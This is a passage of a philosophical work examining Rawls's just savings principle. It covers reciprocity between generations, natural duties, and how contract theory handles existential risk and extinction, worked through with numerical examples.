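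Picchio argues that the parties can't assign a probability to belonging to any particular generation. Rawls's veil excludes any knowledge of likelihoods, and Picchio adds that the parties don't know how many generations come before or after theirs, so they can't divide the probability among them. A Rawlsian has good reason to be wary of such probabilities, because the economist John Harsanyi argued that rational parties would think themselves equally likely to be anyone and would therefore choose average utilitarianism.

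Not knowing how many generations there will be is a weaker reason against saving than it may seem. If there is only one, saving leaves it with 1 instead of 2. If there are two, the options tie, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. With three or more, saving always gives the higher average. The parties don't need an equal chance of belonging to each generation. Under the two-stage principle, every generation after the first has at least 3, so saving has the higher expected value whenever the chance of being first is below one half. A cautious party that considers many probabilities of being first would also agree to save if all of them were below one half.

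It gets harder when the parties can't be sure that a later generation will exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen take the example in which the first generation has 5 units if it doesn't save, and add a coin toss. If the first generation saves, it has 1 unit, and a second generation with 13 units exists only if the coin lands heads. They consider three ways to work out what a party can expect from saving:

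- Give the two possible generations equal weight, although one of them may never exist. The average of 1 and 13 is 7.
- Count three equally likely positions: first generation with heads, second generation with heads, and first generation with tails. The average of 1, 13 and 1 is 5.
- Take the average within each result of the toss, then average the results. Heads gives 7 and tails gives 1, so the answer is 4.

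Under one method saving is better than not saving, under a second the two are equally good, and under a third saving is worse. Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the first two because, over a series of choices, following either one can mean choosing a plan that leaves everyone worse off than an available alternative, however the chance events turn out. Under the third, the parties should not save in this example. Equal chances therefore make the case for saving straightforward only when the number of generations doesn't depend on luck.

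### The generation that comes last

One objection to maximax is that it can recommend sacrificing almost every generation to make one very rich. Picchio can exclude brutal versions, such as Stalin's five-year plans, because they involve outcomes that the parties could hardly accept. An anonymous referee gave him a harder case. Suppose that under some rule every generation but the last lives at level 1 and saves the rest. The last generation inherits the proceeds and is richer than anyone could be under any other rule, so maximax recommends this one. Picchio has already said that level 1 is tolerable, since the first generation has to live at it under his own principle.

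A party with an equal chance of belonging to any generation would usually reject the rule in the hard case. Suppose there are a hundred generations, which have 494 units in total under the two-stage principle. Under the rule in the hard case, ninety-nine of them have 1 unit each, so the last would need more than 395 for the rule to give the party a higher expected share. A party using maximax would choose the rule even if the last generation got only slightly more than it could under any other rule, because maximax compares rules only by their best outcomes.

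Picchio replies that the parties can imagine being the first generation but not the last. Rawls describes society as a system of cooperation from one generation to the next, and Picchio thinks nobody can take part in such a system while regarding their generation as the last. He also argues that, once the veil is lifted, a generation could learn that it was the first to set up fair cooperation. It normally couldn't learn that it was the last, since nobody knows how many generations will follow.

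He allows for exceptions, such as a massive asteroid on its way to Earth or the knowledge that humans will become infertile within a fixed number of generations. Picchio thinks these cases lie outside Rawls's theory. He admits that a known last generation would call for "radical revision" of the theory, or perhaps an entirely new one.

Neither reason justifies treating the first and last generations so differently. Picchio himself says that the number of generations is certainly not infinite, so one of them must be the last, and a party that doesn't know which generation it belongs to can't be sure that it isn't that one. It doesn't matter whether real people could ever find this out, because the parties have to plan for positions they might occupy, even ones they wouldn't recognize. The appeal to cooperation is also weak, because Picchio lets the parties imagine being the first generation,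 which receives nothing from a predecessor, just as the last gives nothing to a successor.

Excluding the last generation doesn't get rid of the problem either. Suppose fifty generations live at level 1, the next one consumes what they have saved, and then the cycle starts again, so that no generation has to be last. Maximax recommends this rule too if the rich generation in each cycle has more than steady growth could ever provide.

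Picchio could give a better reason for rejecting both rules. According to Rawls, the parties first settle the principles for just institutions, then choose a savings rule meant to serve those institutions. A rule that keeps nearly every generation at level 1 defeats this purpose, however rich the exceptions are. But if this purpose limits which savings rules the parties may choose, it also weakens the case for endless growth. Saving has achieved its purpose once a society reaches level 5, unless its institutions need further growth to stay just.

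## Whether the duty rests on reciprocity at all

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described saving as a peculiar case of reciprocity. People normally reciprocate by repaying whoever gave them something, but a generation cannot repay its ancestors and gives to later generations instead. Rawls cut this remark from the revised edition, but he still wrote that a generation passes on capital "in return for" what it received.

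"In return" is an odd phrase for this. If a woman inherits a house from her aunt and later leaves it to her nephew, she has received one gift and made another, but she hasn't repaid her aunt. Most people would say she was free to sell the house and spend the money, so Rawls has to explain why a generation isn't equally free to spend what it inherited.

Rawls does have a rule about people who benefit from what others have done, the principle of fairness. It requires someone to do their part under the rules of an institution if the institution is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. The people who have already borne the burdens then have a right that the beneficiary bear them too. Ancestors who consumed less for our sake seem to have borne such burdens, but nobody voluntarily accepts the roads and courts they grow up with. Rawls found it hard to say what voluntary acceptance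 could mean for a political system that people are born into.

Two unlucky generations help test the other explanations. Suppose again that just institutions need 100 units of capital and the population is constant. The first generation, the founders, inherits nothing. The second, the cheated heirs, inherits only 40 units because its parents received 100 and consumed 60. We can ask of each generation whether it owes its successors anything, how much, and whom it would wrong by refusing.

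### Passing the benefit on

In *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, Gosseries (2009) distinguishes descending, ascending and double reciprocity. In the descending model, each generation gives to the next because it received from the last. In the ascending model, each generation supports the previous one because that generation supported its own elders, as in a pension system where workers support the retired. In double reciprocity, generations repay each other directly, for example when parents pay for their children's schooling and the children later pay for their parents' pensions.

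Only the descending model covers people whom the living will never meet. It is a form of indirect reciprocity, which means returning a benefit to someone other than the person who gave it. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* describes this as A giving to B, and B giving "back" to C.

In *Teorías de la justicia intergeneracional. Una sinopsis*, Gosseries (2015) separates two claims in the descending model. The first is that the present generation owes something to the next *because* it received something from the previous one. The second is that it owes at least the equivalent of *what* it received.

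One objection to the first claim is that a gift doesn't create a debt. If a stranger washes your windshield at a red light without asking, you don't owe him anything. Gosseries answers by comparing someone who inherits and passes nothing on to a free rider, such as a passenger who takes the train without a ticket. The heir profits from their predecessors' sacrifices without bearing a share.

Nobody chooses to be born, so people who inherit from earlier generations are not like passengers who board a train without paying. Someone carried aboard asleep isn't a fare dodger, but he starts to look like one if he stays on for fifty years and insists that the seat is his. Adults treat what they inherit in much this way. They use the power stations, defend their title to inherited land and expect protection from courts they did nothing to set up. This falls short of consent, because they can't easily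 opt out. Still, it seems unfair to claim an inheritance as rightfully one's own while refusing to do what made it possible, even if one never asked for it.

A debt to the previous generation doesn't explain why we should owe anything to the next one. If I borrow money from someone who dies without heirs, I don't then owe it to the next person I meet. Gosseries points out that if our duty to the next generation comes from a debt to the previous one, we must owe something to the dead. That requires the dead to exist in some morally relevant sense. Many citizens don't believe this, and a liberal state isn't supposed to base its policies on disputed metaphysics.

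Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, defends indirect reciprocity and notes that the living have some power over the dead. They can honor or blacken a dead person's reputation, and continue or abandon the projects the dead left behind. Our successors will have the same power over us. If it is good for someone that their work continues after they die, later generations can benefit earlier ones, and the relation is less one-sided than Rawls thought. But this again depends on the disputed claim that the dead have interests.

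Changes in population are a problem for the second claim. Suppose 100 people inherit 1,000 units and have 200 children. If they pass on the same total, each child gets half of what each parent inherited. To pass on the same amount per head, they must leave 2,000 units, twice what they received. If they have only 50 children, the per-head rule lets them consume half of their inheritance. Under either rule, they return an equivalent in some sense, and reciprocity doesn't favor one rule over the other.

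On the descending model, a generation has duties to its successors only because of what it received, so the founders, who received nothing, owe nothing. Gosseries asks how we could then explain what would be wrong with a first generation squandering its capital. The problem also arises in more recent history. The first people to use antibiotics had not inherited a stock of effective drugs preserved by their ancestors. On this model, they would have done no wrong by using the drugs so carelessly that none of them worked for their grandchildren.

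The cheated heirs owe 40 units, because that is what they received. If everyone after them follows the same rule, capital stays at 40, so a single wasteful generation has permanently lowered what all later people can claim. Reciprocity can't explain why the heirs would owe the 100 units they should have received, because they can't owe anything in return for the 60 that never reached them.

Gosseries compares notices that might hang in a mountain hut. One asks hikers to leave the hut as clean as they found it, and another asks them to leave it as clean as they would like to find it. The descending model resembles the first notice, which lets a hiker who arrives at a filthy hut leave it filthy. Rawls's predecessor condition is closer to the second, which gives even the hut's first visitor, or a hiker who follows a messy group, a reason to clean.

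### One project over many generations

Other philosophers have tried to keep reciprocity without treating an inheritance as a debt. Gentile and Sacconi (2026) describe several of these attempts in *Justice Across Generations*, their introduction to a group of papers in *Global Policy*. Joseph Heath (2013) sees successive generations as linked in a long chain of cooperation. Anja Karnein, in *Rawls and the Future* (2022), holds that earlier and later generations can cooperate by contributing to the shared goals of one extended project.

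The *Oxford English Dictionary* shows how people can cooperate in this way without exchanging anything. James Murray edited it for more than thirty years and died in 1915, thirteen years before his successors finished the first edition. They gave him nothing in return, but they worked on the same project, and their work made his worthwhile. If a just society is a project of this sort, people who live centuries apart can be partners in it.

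This idea handles the two test cases better than the descending model does. The founders received nothing, but they are full members of the project, as were the people who wrote the first entries. The cheated heirs' parents stopped doing their share, but the goal is still there, and so is the unfinished work of earlier contributors. Each generation could owe a fair share of the remaining work. The size of that share would depend on a further rule, such as Rawls's savings schedule.

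It is less clear why anyone has to join a project that earlier generations began. Murray agreed to edit the dictionary, and his successors could have turned the job down. Later Egyptians weren't obliged to finish every pyramid that a pharaoh had begun. A defender can reply that people need just institutions whatever else they want, so a just society isn't optional in the way a pyramid is. That is plausible, but it means the duty comes from the importance of just institutions. The work of earlier generations helps explain how the living should contribute, and perhaps adds a reason not to let that work go to waste, but the founders had a duty to build courts before there was any such work to continue.

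The philosopher David Heyd has a more general objection to basing duties between generations on reciprocity. As Gentile and Sacconi report it, if one generation fails to save, its successors can do nothing to correct the injustice. They can't punish the earlier generation, and they can't stop cooperating with it, as a partner who gets nothing could in ordinary cooperation.

A duty can exist even when the person it is owed to has no remedy for its breach. A nurse has duties to an unconscious patient who will never learn whether she performed them. Contemporaries can also hold each other to a duty to save, through taxes and conservation laws. But Heyd is right that saving for later generations differs from cooperation as Rawls usually describes it. Rawls thought that even people with a sense of justice contribute partly because they believe others are doing their share, and may stop if they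 suspect others aren't. The living can't make their saving conditional on what people will do after they are dead.

Christie Hartley, in one of the *Global Policy* papers, bases the duty to later generations on what the living owe each other. To explain her view, Gentile and Sacconi distinguish two ideas of reciprocity in Rawls. Comparative reciprocity concerns fair exchange, and so who gets how much. Noncomparative reciprocity, which Hartley uses, concerns institutions that let citizens live together as free and equal people who respect one another, and it doesn't require an exchange of benefits. In her view, citizens of a liberal democracy owe each other a commitment to building such a community, and they expect later people to inherit and continue it. They also believe that justice gives each person an inviolability that nobody may override, and they know that later people will have it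 too. They would therefore betray their commitment if they wrecked the conditions in which later people could live as equals.

Since this duty depends on what citizens now owe each other, both the founders and the cheated heirs have it, whatever they inherited. They must avoid making a community of equals impossible for their successors, although this doesn't tell them what fraction of output to save. As in Hubin's and Brandstedt's proposals, the living seem to owe this duty to each other. Hartley improves on those proposals by including the moral status of later people in the reason for the duty. But if that status matters so much, it is hard to see why the duty must depend on what contemporaries owe each other at all. People who inherit a dictatorship would have a complaint even if the members of the generation that left it to them had never promised each other anything.

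### A duty that needs no exchange

Some duties among the living don't depend on getting anything back. Gosseries gives the example of someone born with several disabilities, who may always receive more from society than she contributes. Few people think society owes her less for that reason. If justice were only about returning benefits, it would be hard to explain what we owe her, as well as what we owe later generations.

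Rawls held that people have "natural duties" whether or not they have promised anything or accepted any benefit. One is the duty to support just institutions. It requires people to comply with the just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that do not exist yet if they can do so without too great a burden on themselves.

In both editions of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls writes that the savings principle is an interpretation of the duty to uphold and further just institutions, a duty the parties have already accepted by the time they consider saving. So although he also describes saving as a kind of return, he doesn't need that idea to explain why saving is a duty.

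Forster bases what we owe to later people mainly on natural duties. He thinks reciprocity between distant generations doesn't exist "because it cannot exist", and he interprets Rawls's theory primarily as one of impartiality. He adds that under contract law, each party must contribute something but need not receive anything in return. The parties in the original position could likewise bind themselves to benefit people who will give them nothing.

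Rawls argues that the parties could have made the natural duty conditional on a voluntary act, such as accepting an institution's benefits, but would have gained nothing by doing so. Their basic liberties are already secure, and under such a condition citizens would always wonder whether their neighbors had performed the act that binds them. People are more likely to keep to just arrangements if everyone knows that everyone has to. Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, finds Rawls's arguments here sketchy and unsatisfactory.

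Whatever their merits among contemporaries, these arguments give each party a reason to want stable institutions only during its own lifetime. A party that seeks primary goods only for itself loses by accepting a duty to build courts for people not yet born, just as it loses by accepting a savings rule. The original argument against saving therefore also applies to the natural duty.

Rawls can fill the gap with the predecessor condition. The parties would want earlier generations to have upheld and furthered just institutions, so they may not adopt a weaker duty for themselves. Under the natural duty, *actual* people can owe something without first having received anything, but the duty still needs support inside the original position. Forster might say that it needs none, because natural duties hold before any agreement. He cites Rawls's remark that a promise not to kill anyone is normally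 "ludicrously redundant". This is convincing about killing but less so about saving, because we turned to the original position largely to find out how much people owed.

The natural duty does apply to both of the unlucky generations. Since the founders have no just institutions to comply with, they must help to establish them, as far as they can do so without too much cost. The cheated heirs must look after whatever courts and schools still work and start to rebuild the rest. With made-up figures for what successive generations could add without serious hardship, different rules have these results:

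| Rule | Capital the cheated heirs leave | Next generation leaves | Third leaves | Fourth leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave what you received | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Leave what you should have received | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rebuild without too much cost | 50 | 65 | 85 | 100 |

If the heirs must leave what they should have received, they bear the whole loss of 60 units, although they are poor and did nothing wrong. Under the natural duty, they bear 10 of those units and the rest is spread over their successors. Rawls doesn't say how much sacrifice is too much, but his savings schedule suggests an answer, since it sets a low rate for poor societies regardless of who made them poor.

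The cheated heirs may find it unfair that they have to rebuild what their parents consumed. They have a real complaint, but it is against their parents. A woman whose guardian spent her trust fund isn't entitled to spend the trust fund of a child in her care. She can reasonably say that she has less to give, but the proviso about cost already allows for that.

The natural duty also makes it easier to say who has a claim. Under the principle of fairness, people owe obligations to the definite individuals who cooperate with them in some arrangement. Rawls thought that we owe natural duties to persons generally, which suits people whose identities aren't settled yet. The non-identity problem remains, because later people often wouldn't have existed if we had acted differently, so our choices don't leave them worse off. Cormack answers that we can wrong people without harming them, because they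 have rights whoever they turn out to be. If he is correct, someone who grows up without working courts can complain that an earlier generation neglected its duty, even if she would never have been born had that generation done better.

### Solidarity and outsiders

Heyd doubts that Rawls can easily bring later people into his theory. Heyd's chapter *A Value or an Obligation?* (2009) examines the assembly of all generations and the meeting of contemporaries, and argues that Rawls never directly addresses the identity of possible people. Heyd thinks that until this question is answered, we can't fully determine the conditions for including them in the original position. He replaces reciprocity with a weaker ideal of solidarity, which depends on whether people happen to identify with those who come after them. According to Gentile and Sacconi, Heyd later explained our concern for the future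 by treating justice as valuable in itself.

Most people want their country's free institutions to outlast them, and Heyd explains this without inventing an exchange between generations. His view also gives the founders and the cheated heirs a reason to save, but only if they identify with their successors. If they don't, then on his view their successors have no claim against them. The family-line assumption has the same weakness. Treating justice as valuable in itself helps a little, since a generation can be mistaken about what is valuable. But someone can fail to promote a valuable thing without wronging anybody, and a generation that leaves its successors in lawless poverty seems to have wronged them.

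Paden, in *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, comes closer to the natural duty. He regards later generations as outsiders to our society and places our treatment of them under nonideal theory, the part of Rawls's theory that covers injustice and unfavorable conditions. In his view, we should treat them so that they can become members of a just society. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls described a similar duty to help poor societies, which ends once they can run decent institutions of their own.

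Paden's approach suits the cheated heirs particularly well, because their parents broke the rule of strict compliance and nonideal theory is meant to cover such failures. Both the heirs and the founders can ask what would help their successors live in a just society, and the heirs don't have to pretend that their parents behaved well.

Calling our great-grandchildren outsiders is strange, though, because Rawls defines society as cooperation from one generation to the next, which makes them members of our own society. We also have far more control over their circumstances than over those of most foreigners. Paden also relies on the sense of justice that the parties in the original position would have, but Rawls let them assume a sense of justice mainly so that they could trust each other to keep the agreement. If it also gives them a wish for justice for people they will never meet, they are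 no longer mutually disinterested. Paden may be right that Rawls should have relied on this wish openly, since real citizens often have it.

### How much reciprocity is left

The debate over reciprocity now also includes generations that live at the same time. Gentile and Sacconi think that climate change and aging populations have made reciprocity between them harder to rely on. People accept taxes and pension contributions partly because they expect to benefit in turn, and this expectation weakens if each generation thinks the next will be worse off. Suppose four workers each pay 5 units to support one retired person, who receives 20. If the number of workers per retired person later falls to two, they must either pay 10 each or cut the pension to 10. If they cut it, they can say that they still give as much as earlier workers did, but the retired can object that they receive less than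 their predecessors.

The *Global Policy* papers respond to such problems differently. Gosseries keeps reciprocity but applies it to birth cohorts over time, because people who pay as workers later receive as pensioners. Elisabetta Galeotti would instead guarantee people enough at each stage of life. For generations that never meet, Tiziana Andina proposes replacing reciprocity with "vertical justice". Under it, past, present and future people belong to one political community, and the living judge their decisions partly by the effects on its later members. Gentile and Sacconi take no side on whether to keep reciprocity.

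In Rawls's own theory, generations never actually trade with or repay one another. He says that the only economic exchanges between them are "virtual ones", meaning adjustments that the parties make when they settle the savings principle.

Saving doesn't always meet Rawls's broader standard of reciprocity either, which requires that everyone who does their part benefit. Most generations gain from a reasonable savings schedule, but the first generation loses by it, and so does any later generation whose ancestors left it nothing. So reciprocity in this sense can't be what makes saving a duty in every case, since generations that bear only the burden would then have no duty to save.

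Rawls's principle applies the same rule to every generation, regardless of when it lives. Each owes its successors what it could have demanded from its predecessors at the same level of wealth. Gentile and Sacconi's noncomparative sense of reciprocity could cover this rule, while Forster would call it impartiality. Either word is acceptable, as long as readers don't take "reciprocity" to mean that a generation may stop saving once it has returned as much as it received.

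## Extending the test to catastrophic risk and extinction

A generation may leave its successors dangers such as nuclear arsenals, a warming climate and laboratories that can make new diseases, along with capital such as roads and courts. Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, observe that Rawls never discussed the risk of human extinction and that hardly anyone writing about him has either. His treatment of saving assumes that later generations will be better off, so he didn't ask what people owe to successors who might be much worse off, or might not exist. Porter and Gibbons think his predecessor condition can nevertheless answer this question.

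### An argument from Rawls's own premises

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Porter and Gibbons adapt this definition to Rawls, who held that every citizen has two moral powers: a capacity for a sense of justice, and a capacity for a conception of the good, roughly an idea of how one wants to live. On their definition, an existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise these powers. An asteroid or engineered pandemic that killed everyone would count, and so would a worldwide system of oppression that people could never escape, even if nobody died. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

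Their argument goes like this:

1. The parties must agree on principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
2. No generation would want to face an excessive risk of existential catastrophe because its predecessors were negligent.
3. Every generation has to do its share to preserve a just society, and nobody can preserve one if humanity has died out or lives under permanent oppression.
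4. Meeting people's basic needs comes before even the basic liberties, because people can't use their rights without food, safety and the other necessities of life.
5. So each generation has a duty of some kind to reduce existential risk, and the parties must treat it as one of their main concerns.

The fourth premise comes from an often overlooked remark in *Political Liberalism*, where Rawls allows for a principle of basic needs that ranks above his first principle of justice. Porter and Gibbons use it to show that the parties can't treat survival as one policy goal among many. They also insist that their argument isn't utilitarian, because the parties want to protect each citizen's fundamental interests rather than add up the welfare of everyone who might live.

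Rawls lets the parties know only general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons think the dangers of asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics qualify. They list artificial intelligence with the wrong values among the dangers people still dispute. Their argument doesn't depend on settling these disputes, since the parties need to know only that some existential risks are more than negligible.

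Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have a significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, because voters may be too ill-informed, irrational and short-sighted to manage catastrophic risks well.

They also offer an argument that does not appeal to the interests of later generations. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. Even if the true figure were ten times lower, people facing it would not want principles that made it harder to protect themselves. This is convincing, but self-protection covers only dangers that might strike within people's own lifetimes. A generation that put off a catastrophe for two hundred years would have done everything self-protection requires. The duty to people who live after that depends on the predecessor condition, specifically on what a generation would want its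 predecessors to have done.

### What survivors would want

People who inherit thousands of badly guarded warheads have reason to wish their ancestors had been more careful, because the warheads may still go off and kill them.

The case is different when the danger is over before the heirs are born. Suppose a generation runs an experiment that has an even chance of killing everyone and will otherwise provide cheap energy forever. If it succeeds, later generations get the energy and none of the danger, so they have reason to want their ancestors to have run it. If it fails, there are no later generations to ask, so the only people who can apply the predecessor condition are those whose ancestors' gambles succeeded.

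A defender of the condition might reply that people can be glad that a gamble turned out well and still think it was wrong to take it. A girl whose drunk father drives her home safely can say that he shouldn't have driven. But she has a complaint because she could have been hurt. People born after the experiment could not have been hurt by it, because if it had failed they would never have existed. The experimenters' contemporaries could object, since they might have died, but their objection concerns only their own lives.

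A rule for every generation has the same gap. Suppose the rule allows each generation to run a 10 percent risk of ending humanity within its own lifetime, in return for a higher income. The tenth generation exists only if the nine before it survive, and the chance of that is

0.9⁹ ≈ 39 percent.

A party considering this rule weighs the extra income against the one-in-ten chance of an early death, and may accept if the income is high enough. It does not count the 61 percent chance that the tenth generation never lives, because if it turns out to belong to that generation, it is alive.

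The second premise therefore holds for dangers that successors inherit, but it does not support complaints about dangers that had already passed, however reckless it was to take those risks.

### The non-identity problem

Even later people who live with the consequences of a reckless policy run into the non-identity problem when they complain about it. As Finneron-Burns (2015) explains in *What We Owe to Future People*, each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who had conceived a month later would have had a different child. Large policies also change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, the European student exchange program. A country that cut its defenses against pandemics, or built more weapons, would also change where people worked and whom they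 met. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't say that the dangerous policy left them worse off.

Porter and Gibbons reply that duties to later generations come from the nature of social justice, which requires people to cooperate as equals across time as well as space. These duties don't come from the claims of particular people, whom the parties couldn't identify anyway. A generation that leaves each of its successors facing a higher chance of catastrophe acts against the spirit of this cooperation, whoever those successors turn out to be.

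This is a good answer to the question of *who* will live, but a worse one to the question of *whether* anyone will. A landlord owes the next tenant a working smoke alarm no matter who signs the lease. But if the landlord demolishes the building once the last tenant has moved out, no future tenant has received less than a fair share. Similarly, the idea of fair cooperation between generations determines how people should treat any successors they have. Porter and Gibbons need a further premise to show that the cooperation must continue.

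Their third premise may be the one they need, but only on one of its two readings. A duty to preserve a just society could mean keeping institutions just for whoever comes next, or it could mean making sure that somebody comes next. Extinction as such would violate the duty only on the second reading. Rawls mostly assumed that the number of future people was constant, so he did not have to choose between these readings.

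### Parties who can choose to have no descendants

In the example that Gustafsson and Mogensen call Case One, parties who may choose to leave no descendants infer that they are the first generation and consume everything. This looked like an awkward loophole in the argument about saving, but it is more serious in an argument about survival because the parties have chosen extinction. The predecessor condition doesn't rule this out, since the first generation has no predecessors whose conduct it could wish had been different.

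Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that a Rawlsian can't simply forbid the parties to decide which generations will exist, because any decision about how to organize society or how much to save will predictably change the size of later populations.

Gustafsson and Mogensen think another proposal, letting trustees choose on people's behalf, wouldn't solve the problem. If a trustee can represent only someone who exists, and her choice doesn't affect whom she represents, she can work out that her client belongs to the first generation. If she can represent someone who may never exist, she has to decide whether existing would be better for that person than never existing, and it is far from clear that this comparison makes sense.

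On the Evidential View, the parties treat their choice only as evidence about their society, so they cannot infer that they must be the first generation. But they still have to decide how good it would be to learn that their society may have no second generation.

### Averaging over people who may never live

Gustafsson and Mogensen address this question in Case Two, where the first generation has 5 units if it doesn't save. If it saves, it has 1 unit, and a second generation with 13 units exists only if a coin lands heads. The value of saving depends on whether the parties weight generations, positions or outcomes of the toss.

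The middle column of the table gives the results at even odds. The last column, which Gustafsson and Mogensen don't calculate, shows how likely a second generation would have to be for saving to be worth more than 5.

| What the parties weight | Value of saving at even odds | Chance of a second generation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Any chance above zero |
| Positions | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | More than 1/2 |
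| Outcomes | (7 + 1)/2 = 4 | More than 2/3 |

Weighting generations equally has the strange consequence that a future generation with a one-in-a-million chance of existing counts as much as one that is certain to exist. Saving in Case Two would be worth 7 whether the risk of having no second generation was 90 percent or 10 percent, so the parties would see no point in reducing that risk from 90 to 10 percent. Gustafsson and Mogensen say that on this view all that matters is whether future lives remain possible.

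Weighting positions equally avoids this, but it requires a party to think that a fair coin has probably landed heads, because two of the three positions occur with heads. Gustafsson and Mogensen note that this invites Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" objection. Bostrom imagined a philosopher who is sure, without having looked, that the universe contains an enormous number of people, because a crowded universe offers more positions in which he could find himself.

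Their main objection is that both methods can lead people to a plan that is worse for everyone. In an example that shows this, the first generation chooses between a cautious path and a bold one. On either path, what it gets depends on an event that has a 50% chance of happening. If the event happens on the bold path, the first generation then decides whether to create a second.

| Plan | If the event happens | If it does not |
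|---|---|---|
| Cautious path | First generation has 2 | First generation has 10 |
| Bold path, no second generation | First generation has 3 | First generation has 11 |
| Bold path, create a second generation if the event happens | First has 7, second has 1 | First generation has 11 |

Suppose the parties weight generations equally. If they took the bold path and the event happened, they would create a second generation, because the first would then have 7 units and the second 1, an average of 4, whereas the first generation alone would have 3. Knowing this, they expect the bold path to give the first generation 9 units on average and the second generation 1, for an overall average of 5. The cautious path is worth 6, so they take it and end up with 2 or 10. But the same people could have had 3 or 11 by taking the bold path and not creating a second generation. Gustafsson and Mogensen construct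 a similar case in which parties who weight positions equally end up with 1 or 17 when they could have had 2 or 18.

Parties who average within outcomes avoid the trap because they give each complete outcome the same score at every stage of the plan. In the example, the bold path scores 4 if the event happens and 11 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 7.5. The parties take that path and create the second generation if they get the chance. Gustafsson and Mogensen call this rule ex post average utilitarianism, and they think parties who accept the Evidential View would choose it.

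This rule gives extinction no weight of its own, as an example of ours (not from Gustafsson and Mogensen's paper) shows. Under a safe policy, two generations are certain to have 5 units each. Under a risky policy, the first generation has 6 units, and there is a 50% chance of a second generation with 6 units and a 50% chance of none. The safe policy scores 5. The risky policy scores 6 whether or not there is a second generation, so its expected score is 6, and the parties choose it, accepting a 50% chance of extinction for one extra unit per generation.

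Weighting generations or positions equally also favors the risky policy. So does maximin, because the worst-off person who ever lives has 6 units under the risky policy and 5 under the safe one. None of these rules counts the absence of the second generation as a loss to anyone. A utilitarian who added up welfare would choose the safe policy, which has a total of 10 units, compared with an expected 9 under the risky one. But Rawls set out to replace utilitarianism, and Porter and Gibbons say they aren't relying on it.

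A little algebra shows when the averaging rule does discourage a risk of extinction. Let the first generation have *x* units and the second *y*, and suppose a risky policy would add *g* units for everyone who lives but bring a probability *p* that the second generation never exists. The policy changes the expected average by

*g* − *p*(*y* − *x*)/2.

If the two generations would be equally well off, the parties accept the risk for any gain. If the second would be richer, they demand compensation, which must be more than 2 units for everyone when *x* is 5, *y* is 13 and *p* is one half. If the second would be poorer, extinction raises the average. The rule therefore favors extinction when the first generation has 8 units and the second would have 4, even if 4 units are enough for a perfectly good life.

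Gustafsson and Mogensen give an example of their own in which the rule leads to a similar result. One option gives the first generation 6 units and the second 2 for certain. The other is a gamble with equal chances that both generations have 1 unit or that the first has 9 and the second never exists. The gamble scores 5 and the certain option 4, so the rule favors the gamble. Yet the gamble is worse for each generation, assuming that generation exists. The first can expect 5 units instead of 6, and the second 1 instead of 2. Gustafsson and Mogensen reply that the parties needn't care about this, because the gamble makes them more likely to belong to the first generation. By their count, that chance rises from one half to three quarters.

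Gustafsson and Mogensen also reply to the general complaint that average utilitarianism conflicts with our moral judgments. They say that such judgments don't move the parties, who are concerned only with their own ends. But they admit that these conflicts might still count against the contract method as a whole, and the parties' indifference to extinction seems to do so. When Rawls found that his parties would save nothing, he concluded that he had described their situation wrongly. If they would also end human history for a small increase in income, that is at least as good a reason to think that something is missing from the description. Picchio's proposal that the parties can't imagine belonging to the last generation wouldn't supply what is missing, because they then couldn't weigh the risk of making themselves the last.

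### Collapse, oppression and violent death

The predecessor condition works much better for catastrophes that leave people alive. We can change the invented example so that, if things go badly, the second generation exists but has only 1 unit, because institutions have collapsed or a tyranny has taken over.

| Policy | If things go well | If things go badly | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
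| Even odds of extinction | 6 and 6 | 6 and nobody | 6 |
| Even odds of collapse | 6 and 6 | 6 and 1 | 4.75 |

The parties now refuse the risk. Refusing is also the maximin choice, since the worst outcome is 1 unit under the policy that risks collapse and 5 under the safe one. A party might turn out to be one of the people living after the collapse, and those people can say what they would have wanted from their predecessors.

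Citizens of a collapsed society can object to the reckless policy that caused the collapse even if they owe their existence to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which an action harms people if it causes them to live below a certain threshold, whether or not they would otherwise have existed. Rawls's savings principle supplies such a threshold, namely the conditions for just institutions. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar position through a different contract theory, T. M. Scanlon's, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle in Scanlon's theory are generic, meaning that they belong to anyone in a certain position rather than to a named individual. "Citizen of a collapsed society" is such a position, so anyone in it has an objection, but no one occupies the position of someone who was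 never born.

The condition also explains why it matters that a catastrophe is permanent, as Porter and Gibbons's definition requires. Suppose each of fifty generations would have 5 units in normal times and 1 unit under a tyranny. A tyranny that lasts one generation lowers the average only to 4.92, while one that begins after the first generation and never ends lowers it to 1.08. A party is very likely to live under the permanent tyranny and unlikely to live under the short one, so it has much more reason to want its predecessors to have prevented the permanent one.

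Most of the ways humanity might die out, such as an asteroid strike or a pandemic, would kill people who exist and want to go on living, whereas in Case Two's coin toss a generation simply fails to appear. If their predecessors could have prevented the disaster, the people it kills have the same sort of complaint as the victims of a tyranny. Porter and Gibbons's second premise therefore applies to many extinction risks, but because of the people who would die, not everyone who would have lived afterwards.

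The people who would have lived afterwards can still affect the average. Suppose the first generation has 5 units and a plague leaves the second with 1. If humanity then dies out, the average is 3. If it recovers and fifty more generations have 5 units each, the average is 4.92, so the parties would rather learn that humanity recovered. That is the right preference, but they hold it only because the later generations are well off. If each of the fifty had only 2 units, the average would be 2.04, and the parties would prefer extinction.

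### Changing who is in the original position

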